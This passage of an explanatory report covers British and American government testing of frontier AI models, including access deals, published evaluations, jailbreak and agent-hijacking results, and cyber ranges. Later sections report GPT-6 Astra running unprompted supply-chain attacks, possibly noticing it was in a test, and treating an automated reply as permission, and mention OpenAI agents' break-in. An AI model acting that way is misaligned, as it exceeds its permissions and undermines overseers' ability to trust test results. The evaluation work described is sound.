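The drawback is turnover. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped set up the Taskforce, returned to his university work after six months. Of the three research directors Hogarth named in February 2024, only Chris Summerfield still holds the post. The institute's website lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. At least three people have run the institute since the start of 2025, one of them as interim director.

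Some of this turnover is useful. One of the current research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind and presumably knows how a leading company works now. But when the people who built a test leave, their knowledge of why they designed it that way goes with them. Their successors need that knowledge to judge whether a surprising score comes from the model or from the test.

A secondment is less disruptive than a permanent hire because the person works for the institute while keeping a job elsewhere. Gal kept his post at Oxford, and the founders of a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, joined the Taskforce to design tests of AI's effects on society. A partnership with Canada's institute allowed the two governments to exchange staff. The UK government also thanked companies that had offered to second people. A secondee from a developer would know the latest methods,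 but would still work for a company with a strong interest in how its rivals' unreleased models perform. The institute could keep such a person away from live tests and have them train colleagues, but it would then lose some of the benefit of the secondment.

Research is probably the best way to keep permanent staff current. The AI Security Institute offers recruits "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure", five days a year for learning and the chance to publish. It also publicly released Inspect, its software for running tests. Businesses and other governments have adopted it, and outside users can find faults that its developers missed. But researchers working on papers have less time to test models that companies are about to launch, so managers have to decide which matters more.

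The institute also pays outside organisations for expertise. It has more than £15 million for research grants, and by February 2024 it had over 20 partner organisations. One of the first was ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Another was the security firm Trail of Bits. Partners like these can start work immediately, which mattered when the Taskforce was weeks old, but they keep much of the expertise when the contract ends. They do not solve the problem of independence either, because ARC Evals had already worked with two of the developers, and the person leading Trail of Bits' work for the Taskforce had earlier led a safety evaluation at OpenAI.

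Intelligence agencies and national laboratories can supply people who know about weapons and cyberattacks. Some of the British institute's staff came from intelligence agencies. In the United States, the Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and in October 2024 President Biden told the American institute to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. These organisations keep experts for whole careers, so they lose less knowledge. However, the testing body has to fit in with their priorities, and their weapons experts may know little about drawing out a language model's full capabilities.

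Combining the two kinds of knowledge in one person is difficult. The British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, and in May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco to recruit more technical staff. But some roles need a security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. Someone who has just arrived from a Californian company may therefore be excellent at elicitation but not be allowed to know which steps in making a weapon are hard.

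### Rules on conflicts of interest

Taskforce appointees had to follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest, and the civil service's business appointment rules covered them when they left. Those rules can require departing officials to seek approval before taking a new job, and the approval may come with a waiting period or a ban on lobbying former colleagues.

Shares in an AI developer are the clearest conflict of interest. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. His stake would have grown by less than 225 times, because new investors dilute old ones, but he has called selling "expensive". The sale removed any doubt about his motives. A government that expects the same of a researcher may be asking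 them to give up a large gain as well as take a large pay cut.

Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to manage than those over shares. A tester on an 18-month contract may hope to work next for the company whose model they are testing, and might soften a finding without noticing. The business appointment rules apply only when the tester leaves, after the testing is over. A long ban on joining developers would address the temptation, but it would also deter many of the people the institute most wants, who come because they can return to those companies afterwards. The institute could instead give each model to testers with different backgrounds and record who stood aside from which test, which would deter far fewer people.

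### From a promise to a connection

In June 2023 Sunak announced that the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Officials had agreed those words with the companies but had not settled what they meant. Access could mean handing over a model's weights, putting the model on secure government computers, or just providing a link to a model running on the company's own machines.

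According to TIME, the government asked AI companies for their models' weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and because other governments, democratic or not, would then ask for them too. Officials soon found they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

A link to the company's computers could also let employees watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them. The two sides agreed that the companies would not keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. They would ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Irving reasoned that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one.

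The theory is reasonable for most models. It would fail for a model whose developer had removed the dangerous material from its training data, and the test would then exaggerate the risk. The testers also had no obvious way to check that the companies were not keeping logs. The agreement also weakened one of the main arguments for government testing, that only a state knows the secrets of real weapons. Officials with the right clearance could still use those secrets to choose questions and judge answers, but they could not include them in prompts to the model.

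Companies made broader promises at the Bletchley summit. Hogarth counted nine that had agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) listed four that had promised the British institute access before release: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The government told Parliament that the companies would "work with the institute to allow for pre-deployment testing" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). That wording does not specify which version of a model the testers would get or for how long.

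By the following spring, some people doubted that the companies were keeping their word. Relying on press reports, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, wrote in May 2024 that three of the four main developers had not given the requested access to their latest models. On 28 May a House of Commons committee said it was "concerned" by such suggestions, and Computer Weekly reported that it had asked the government to confirm which models the AI Safety Institute had tested. The AI Safety Institute had said a week earlier that it had seen "real engagement" from the companies and had tested one frontier model before its release.

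These accounts are compatible, since one model tested before release is roughly what one would expect if one developer in four had cooperated. Access then improved, and by January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models. TIME named three that the institute had tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By October 2025 the total had passed 30, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the arrangement was still voluntary.

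In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release. The centre that succeeded it signed more agreements in May 2026. The American and British institutes had already agreed to make their testing compatible, and they later tested a version of Claude together. TIME suggested that the Americans might be better placed in the long run because they could, if necessary, secure access for themselves alone. Most of the leading developers are American companies, and Britain has little legal power over them.

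### What a tester needs

Testers need time, partly because models are erratic. Suppose a model can break into a certain practice network, but succeeds in only 5 per cent of attempts. The chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

so ten attempts would reveal the ability only 40 per cent of the time, and the testers would need about 60 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Each attempt may take hours, and the company may limit how many can run at once. Better prompts and tools can raise the success rate, but developing them takes time too. A week of access might therefore be enough to find the obvious dangers and miss the rest.

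Testers also need a model close to the one the public will get. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and even override its safety features. It warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a company gives testers one version and sells another. This can happen unintentionally. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, so testing earlier often means testing a less finished version. Testers could start early and repeat a smaller set of tests on the final version, provided that the company tells them when it has changed something.

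Testers also need a version without safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. If they have only the protected version, they must break the safeguards before they can measure anything else. The New York Times reported that the British institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT. Testers can often break the safeguards, but doing so leaves less time for testing, and the method they use may also make the model perform worse.

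Finally, testers need to know how the company made the model. Without seeing the training data, they cannot easily tell whether a model solved a problem or had memorized the answer. Having the developer's own test results would also help them avoid spending a short visit repeating the same tests. It is unclear how much of this information the British institute gets. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that its researchers "do not receive information about how top AI models are trained and created", but the institute's website claims "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". The institute may learn about a company's general methods without getting the details of any one model.

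Access to weights could eventually matter as well, but in early 2025 the institute had neither the expertise nor the infrastructure to examine those of a frontier model. Irving thought some of the experiments needed for greater confidence could happen only inside the companies. He said the institute would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it built a team that could use them.

### What a voluntary agreement cannot guarantee

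A company that signs an agreement can still deliver the model two days before launch, decline to provide a version without safeguards, take no action on the findings, or decide not to renew. The testers' only sanction is to complain, and they may lose access to the next model if they do. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Ministers have a similar reason to stay on good terms with the companies, which can expand or shrink their business in Britain. The AI industry there was worth £5.8 billion in 2023.

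The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed giving the British institute a legal right of access to models, training data and documents, and giving it and other regulators the power to block a release. It argued that testing is "meaningless" without such powers. That goes too far, since the British institute's red team reports its findings to companies and says that they strengthen their safeguards in response. The case for a right of access is better, because testers could report bad results without worrying about losing access to the next model, and reluctant companies would have to provide the same access as helpful ones.

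Powers like these would be expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, well above the British institute's £66 million, and suggested that fees from industry might have to cover the difference. Legal powers would also not solve the staff shortage, because even if a law made companies hand over models by a certain date, the government would still have to employ people who could test them. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but it had not yet put them before Parliament by January 2025, when TIME looked at the institute's first year.

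## The first published tests and the change of mission, 2024–2025

On 19 November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint report on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic saw the initial findings before it released the model on 22 October, but the public had to wait another four weeks for the report, when the findings could no longer affect the release. American reports of this kind stopped in 2026, so the 2024 report is still a good example of how much a government can publish about a model it tested before release.

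### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institutes ran separate tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They compared the new Claude with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Anyone could already use those three, so the comparison gave a rough idea of what the release would add.

In most of the tests, Claude worked as an agent. The testers' software sent Claude a task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Claude proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the record. This cycle repeated until Claude finished or ran out of steps. Before the real test, the testers practised on a separate set of tasks so that they could fix faulty prompts and tools.

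The British hacking test had 47 challenges, each with a hidden string to find. Fifteen came from a public competition, and experts wrote the other 32 privately, partly so that Claude could not have seen them in training. Within ten attempts at each, Claude solved 90 per cent of the 29 easiest, which suit a technical person who knows little about security. At "apprentice" level, meaning one to three years of professional experience, it solved 36 per cent of 14 challenges, and the best comparison model solved 29 per cent. The difference is five challenges against four, which is very weak evidence that Claude was better. The short public version, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, gave the two percentages but not the number of challenges.

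The British testers also tried helping Claude with some challenges it had failed. One required exploiting three flaws. Claude consistently found two but could not break the cryptography, even with hints. This result is more useful to officials than a plain failure because it indicates which skills a human attacker would have to supply.

The American institute used Cybench, a public collection of 40 hacking challenges. Claude solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. None of the four models solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. The institute also asked Claude to improve nine machine-learning programs, on a scale where 0 is the original program and 100 is the best human result. Claude averaged 57, but its lead over its predecessor was not statistically significant.

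The American institute tested Claude on biology with multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. Human experts clearly beat Claude on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. Claude did about as well as the experts on tables and, with biology software, slightly outscored them on DNA and protein sequences. None of the questions was about weapons. The testers recommended uplift trials in a real laboratory, because a good score on the questions may not translate into success in laboratory work.

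The safeguards did badly against a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals, which the British testers had developed for the previous Claude and reused unchanged on the new one. With one attempt per request, it got compliant answers to 78 per cent of one set of harmful requests, and with five attempts it got them to 98 per cent. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, so the testers also checked Claude's score on hard science questions, which fell only from 60.6 to 60.1 per cent.

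*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, found both the biology and the safeguard results alarming. The safeguard results justify more alarm because those tests measured the failure directly. But they were no reason to single out Claude, since researchers had already broken the safeguards on other companies' models in similar ways.

### What the institutes left out

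The institutes warned against treating their results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release. They had tested a pre-release version for a limited time, with only one type of agent. They had also spent less on each task than a human expert would have cost, in some cases far less, so an attacker with a bigger budget might get more out of the model.

The testers labelled the jailbreaks only as "Known Attack #1" and so on, published descriptions of only some of the private hacking challenges, and withheld a British set of 115 questions asking for help with crimes. This secrecy was sensible because developers could train their models on published challenges, and a named jailbreak would help criminals.

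The British institute also withheld all its biology results, saying only that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". This is harder to defend because, although the details might have been dangerous, one sentence on whether Claude did better than its predecessor would have revealed little. Readers could not tell whether the institute had found something worrying or nothing. The institutes did not say how many days of access they had, or whether Anthropic changed anything in response to their findings.

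### The test of o1

On 18 December 2024 the institutes published a second report, on o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists four other American agencies that lent experts. Experts from two of them, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, read the records of the hacking attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were.

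| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning programs | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

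The strange entry for o1 comes from the full technical report, in which US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave o1's apprentice-level score as 46 per cent in the summary and 36 per cent in the results. Neither edition explains the difference. The lower figure also doesn't fit the 13 challenges they counted at that level, since solving four would give 31 per cent and solving five would give 38. Claude's score on the apprentice-level challenges rose from 36 per cent in November to 46 per cent in December, although the model was the same. It had probably solved five of 14 the first time and six of 13 the second, and with so few challenges a ten-point gain can mean very little.

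The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their agents to help it recover from errors, and warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. Its 50 per cent score in software engineering may therefore partly reflect a fault that OpenAI could fix.

The o1 report had no section on safeguards, possibly because the tested version lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. Without that section, readers could not compare OpenAI's safeguards with Anthropic's.

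In a small experiment described in the o1 report, the American testers rewrote 200 multiple-choice questions about DNA and protein sequences so that the models had to supply the answers themselves. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the models had been getting some answers right by elimination. However, some of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379, and a biologist might well have found them good enough. The format of a test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it would be in practice.

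All these scores are now out of date. In tests that CAISI published in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent on Cybench, and the easier tests have since stopped distinguishing between the best models.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the British institute two months after the o1 report. He announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI. The government argued that concentrating on serious threats would protect the public, and that the resulting public confidence would help the economy grow.

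The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. Neither of the 2024 reports had included a test for bias, and the institute had already consulted the Home Office about its secret questions on crime. It also remained interested in accidents and in systems that escape human control. In March 2025 the AI Security Institute published its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control.

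The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the exclusion of bias, with some force, since people can already lose jobs or loans because of biased software, while an AI-assisted biological attack is still a prediction. But bias depends heavily on how an employer or a bank uses a model, so the regulators that supervise employers and banks are probably better placed to look for it. The new remit is reasonable if those regulators have people who can run the tests, but if they don't, the government has stopped looking for bias.

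The American change went further. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into CAISI in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The new centre would help American companies innovate and focus its testing on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Much of the old work continued under the new name. OpenAI has described voluntary work with both governments' bodies, including attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse and tests of its products for security flaws.

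The most important additions were about other countries. CAISI now had to assess the abilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign models, the state of international competition, and whether foreign models carried security flaws or hostile influence. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directed it to publish evaluations of the leading Chinese models. These tasks, together with CAISI's duty to defend American industry abroad, made its neutrality easier to doubt, though supporters can argue that somebody ought to check the Chinese models because American companies were already installing them.

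### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had become popular worldwide that January. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, testers ran 19 benchmarks on three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

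The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where NIST reported that the American model solved "over 20% more tasks". In scores that CAISI published for the same models in December, Opus 4 got 66.7 per cent on a test of fixing real software bugs and DeepSeek V3.1 got 54.8, so Opus solved about 22 per cent more tasks but was only 12 percentage points ahead. On a broad test of knowledge, the gap was about one point. DeepSeek V3.1 also beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests, although GPT-5 beat both models.

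The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. Testers used malicious instructions to try to divert agents built on each model from the user's task. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents using leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

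CAISI also asked the models questions (190, according to the security news site iHLS) about sensitive subjects in Chinese history and politics. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

### Objections to the test

NIST overgeneralised about cost when it announced that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". The figure behind this, a 35 per cent saving, came from a single American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* noted that GPT-5 mini is smaller than DeepSeek's V3.1. CAISI had matched the two by performance instead of size, which is the right choice for a buyer, who pays for results.

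The multiples also don't show how common the problems were. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched party talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 per cent for American models. An American company using V3.1 in English would have found the difference quite small. The test was also one-sided, because it counted only the Chinese government's narratives, so a model could have repeated misleading claims made in Washington without lowering its score.

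A year before these jailbreak results, the British institute's jailbreak had beaten an American model almost as thoroughly. The two tests used different attacks and questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Even so, the results suggest that weak safeguards were a problem for the whole industry, and that the American companies had since made more progress on it than DeepSeek had.

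Lutnick made the results harder to trust by introducing them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and declaring that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) then attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report itself. A reader in Hong Kong might reasonably have concluded that the testers had taken a side before they began testing.

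### Can CAISI be neutral?

CAISI's next reports were more careful. In December 2025 it published a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It rated Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models in hacking and software. Kimi did, however, get the highest score of all seven models on one of the mathematics tests. It matched about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI warned readers not to compare those figures with DeepSeek's from September, because it had since expanded the set of questions.

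CAISI (2026) reported on 1 May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models, while DeepSeek itself said it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. The two used different tests, and some of CAISI's were not public. V4 scored 90 per cent on a well-known set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96, but 44 per cent on CAISI's private software test, against GPT-5.5's 78. Developers may have trained on the public questions or chosen the tests that suited them, so the private result is better evidence for anyone deciding whether to buy.

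The eight-month figure depends on how CAISI combined its scores. It used a simple ability-minus-difficulty model and gave equal weight to five subjects. Abstract reasoning, with one test in the published results, therefore counted as much as mathematics, with three. DeepSeek did badly at abstract reasoning and very well at mathematics, so different weights would have produced a different gap.

Two features of the V4 report count against the idea that CAISI simply produces the results its government wants. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not drop the ones DeepSeek did well on. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven tests, after giving the opposite impression in September. Its later findings on Chinese models were also mixed. In July 2026, for example, CAISI reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)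 that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried had worked on the model.

CAISI's choice of questions is still not neutral. The government told it to publish tests of Chinese models, and it measures political influence from only one direction. But a test can be accurate even if whoever ordered it wanted a particular answer, as long as the testers fix their methods beforehand and publish the results even when they disappoint their government.

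Comparative tests are also useful to buyers, whatever the motive for running them. A company choosing a model to read its employees' email needs to know how easily a malicious message could take control of it. Sellers often don't say (Z.ai published no results on hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2), and most buyers could not run the tests themselves. Buyers outside the United States should pay more attention to CAISI's individual scores than to its press releases. They might also give more weight to joint work, such as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), because Britain has less to gain than the United States from a bad result for a Chinese company.

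### A checklist for reading a published result

- Which version of the model did the testers use, and did it have working tools?
- Were the safeguards on? CAISI switched off the outer layer of protection on American models to measure what they could do, then left it on to measure how well it worked.
- Who was running the model? CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that the developer's own service might behave differently, especially in tests of safeguards.
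- How many attempts did the model get, with what tools and budget? Claude solved 32.5 per cent of the Cybench challenges when it had ten tries at each, but its average on a single try was 26.5 per cent.
- How many tasks lie behind each percentage, and what does the margin of error cover? The margins in the 2024 reports allowed for a different choice of tasks but not for a better-designed agent.
- Why did the testers choose those comparison models, and did every model get equal help? In the November 2024 test the institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Claude, and they warned that this could create arbitrary differences.
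- If the result is a ratio such as "12 times more likely", what are the two rates?
- Could the model have seen the questions in training? Claude did slightly worse on the private British challenges than on the public ones, but there were too few to tell whether memorisation was the reason.
- Did the testers choose their tests before they saw any results?
- Which subjects did they leave out or keep secret, and did they give a reason?
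- How long did they have the model, and what did the developer change afterwards?
- Could another laboratory repeat the test? In late 2024, according to NIST, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. They did so mainly to learn how to test jointly, and they could choose old, easy tests because the scores themselves hardly mattered.

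## Keeping tests current as models improved, 2025–2026

In the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no model solved a hacking challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. By May 2026, two models could do almost all of UK AISI's own hacking tasks of eight hours or longer, so the tasks, though still sound, could no longer measure how good the best models were.

### Why tests go out of date

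The most obvious reason tests go out of date is saturation, when models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. Suppose one model fails one task in 50 and another fails one in 500. On a fifty-task test, they would score about 98 and 100 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error, even though the first model fails ten times as often. Models can also surpass a test's human baseline. On the AI Security Institute's written questions, experts scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models have since far surpassed the experts in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. The biology questions can still rank models, but they no longer help to determine whether a model knows as much as an expert.

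Test questions also leak, because developers train models on internet text that includes published tests and discussions of the answers. Leakage may partly explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on CAISI's private software test than on well-known science questions.

A result can go out of date even if the test and the model stay the same, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats a successful test as a lower bound on what a system can do. Results also depend heavily on computing time. The AI Security Institute gave models up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) for its simulated network attacks, and the score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still rising at the limit. Developers also update models between product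 launches, and one such update to Mythos Preview completed a simulation that no model had completed before.

Models increasingly pick up signs that they are in a test. In September 2026 UK AISI reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested on a simulated internet with some safeguards off. The model carried out unprompted supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the institute's main reservation was that the model might have noticed the simulation. That could bias the result in either direction, since a model might behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that no real person will suffer.

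The same test shows why checking only whether an agent reached its goal isn't enough. Before an attack, GPT-6 Astra frequently asked whether it was allowed to go ahead, and an automated reply left the decision to the model. GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Someone therefore has to read what agents do, and a single run can last for days. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Evaluators can also ask another model to read the transcripts, but METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, had trouble with this when investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its chief scientist said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' own reasoning,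 according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, so people still need to check at least a sample.

### Measuring hacking ability in hours

UK AISI has a suite of short hacking tasks (95, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). In each, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Percentage scores on such a suite are hard to compare over time because they depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a given reliability.

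The institute first gives each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It then runs the models and looks at how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. Researchers usually fit a logistic curve to results like these. For a task that takes an expert *t* minutes, the model's chance of success is

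p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

where *a* reflects the model's ability and *b* is the penalty for each doubling of the task's length. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon:

log₂ t₈₀ = (a − ln 4) / b

If *a* is 5.39 and *b* is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is 16 minutes. The same model's 50 per cent horizon would be about 42 minutes, which is longer because the model may fail half the tasks. I chose these values to match the institute's estimate of the 80 per cent horizon for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An 80 per cent threshold is sensible for measuring whether a model can work alone. It is less suitable for measuring danger, because an attacker who can try again for a few dollars may accept a much lower success rate.

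The institute fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. The second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was dropped from the data. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, which makes it less likely that the fast growth was peculiar to the institute's own tasks.

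Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. The institute could not say whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and little data on how long people took to complete them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. But if a model could solve 80 per cent of all such tasks, there would be a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶) that it could solve all six in a random sample. The suite's longest task takes 12 hours, so the institute couldn't test how long tasks had to be before the models started to fail.

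### What a yearly update would miss

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. The table applies this formula to a test suite that an evaluation body renews every January, assuming the best model has a two-hour horizon at renewal.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon by the next January |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (UK AISI, November 2025) | 2.8 times | 5.7 hours |
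| 4.7 months (UK AISI, February 2026) | 5.9 times | 11.7 hours |
| 4.2 months (METR, software tasks) | 7.2 times | 14.5 hours |

With an eight-month doubling time, a suite whose longest task takes 12 hours would still have some hard tasks left at the end of the year, but with a doubling time of 4.7 months it would have almost none. The body would then have to renew the suite about every seven months to keep models from advancing further between updates than they would in a year at the slower rate.

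Even that would have been too slow in 2026. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at the February rate, but Mythos Preview launched less than seven months after Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have been a little below the trend line, but that would explain only a small part of the difference. Evaluation bodies should therefore add hard tasks whenever the best models approach the limit, rather than on a fixed schedule.

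Longer tasks are also more expensive to prepare. Each human baseline for a 12-hour task takes at least 12 hours of an expert's time. For tasks 5.9 times as long, it would take about 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks, and an evaluation body needs baselines from several experts because some work faster than others. The body could save money by estimating how long the tasks take people, but the horizon would then depend partly on guesses.

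The institute has kept its old suite useful by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task. It says that without this cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The cap makes old and new models comparable, but it is very low. In a later test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73.1 million tokens, at a cost of $168. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6, and real attackers can spend more. The capped figure is good evidence of the rate of progress, but officials who want to know what a model could do to a company should look at tests with much larger budgets.

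### Harder tests, and how long they lasted

UK AISI began by adapting public hacking puzzles. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring on a defended network. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten attempts in results published in May 2026, and Mythos Preview did better. The institute had two ranges at the time, and neither included active defenders.

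The next range, "Zero Energy", was much harder. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate protected networks and automated security software. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The newest models had therefore already saturated the range when it became public.

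The result was still useful because the institute also reported time and cost. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Cost per success can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100 per cent, so it is a good measure once models start passing a test.

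But the range was easier to attack than a well-defended company's network in some important ways. No security staff watched the network or responded to the attack, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

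The institute needed the newest models for its tests to be useful, and its access to them became less certain in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described reports that the White House had asked American developers to wait until US authorities had tested their models. The White House reversed that request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

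### Free software and shared tests

Inspect, UK AISI's free software, helps most with elicitation. An evaluator specifies the tasks or questions, how the model attempts them, and how the results are scored. Because these are separate pieces of code, the evaluator can give an old set of tasks to a new agent with better tools without changing the scoring. That makes it much easier to find out whether a model failed in 2025 because it lacked the ability or because its agent was poor. Inspect also records the agent's steps so that evaluators can review them later.

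In November 2024 the AI Security Institute added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of tests that anyone could run, and offered a bounty for new tests and agent designs. Sharing tests spreads the work of writing them among many organisations, but also makes them more likely to leak. An evaluation body can sensibly publish the software and some practice tasks while keeping private the tasks that will inform a decision about a dangerous ability.

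### NIST's exclusive data

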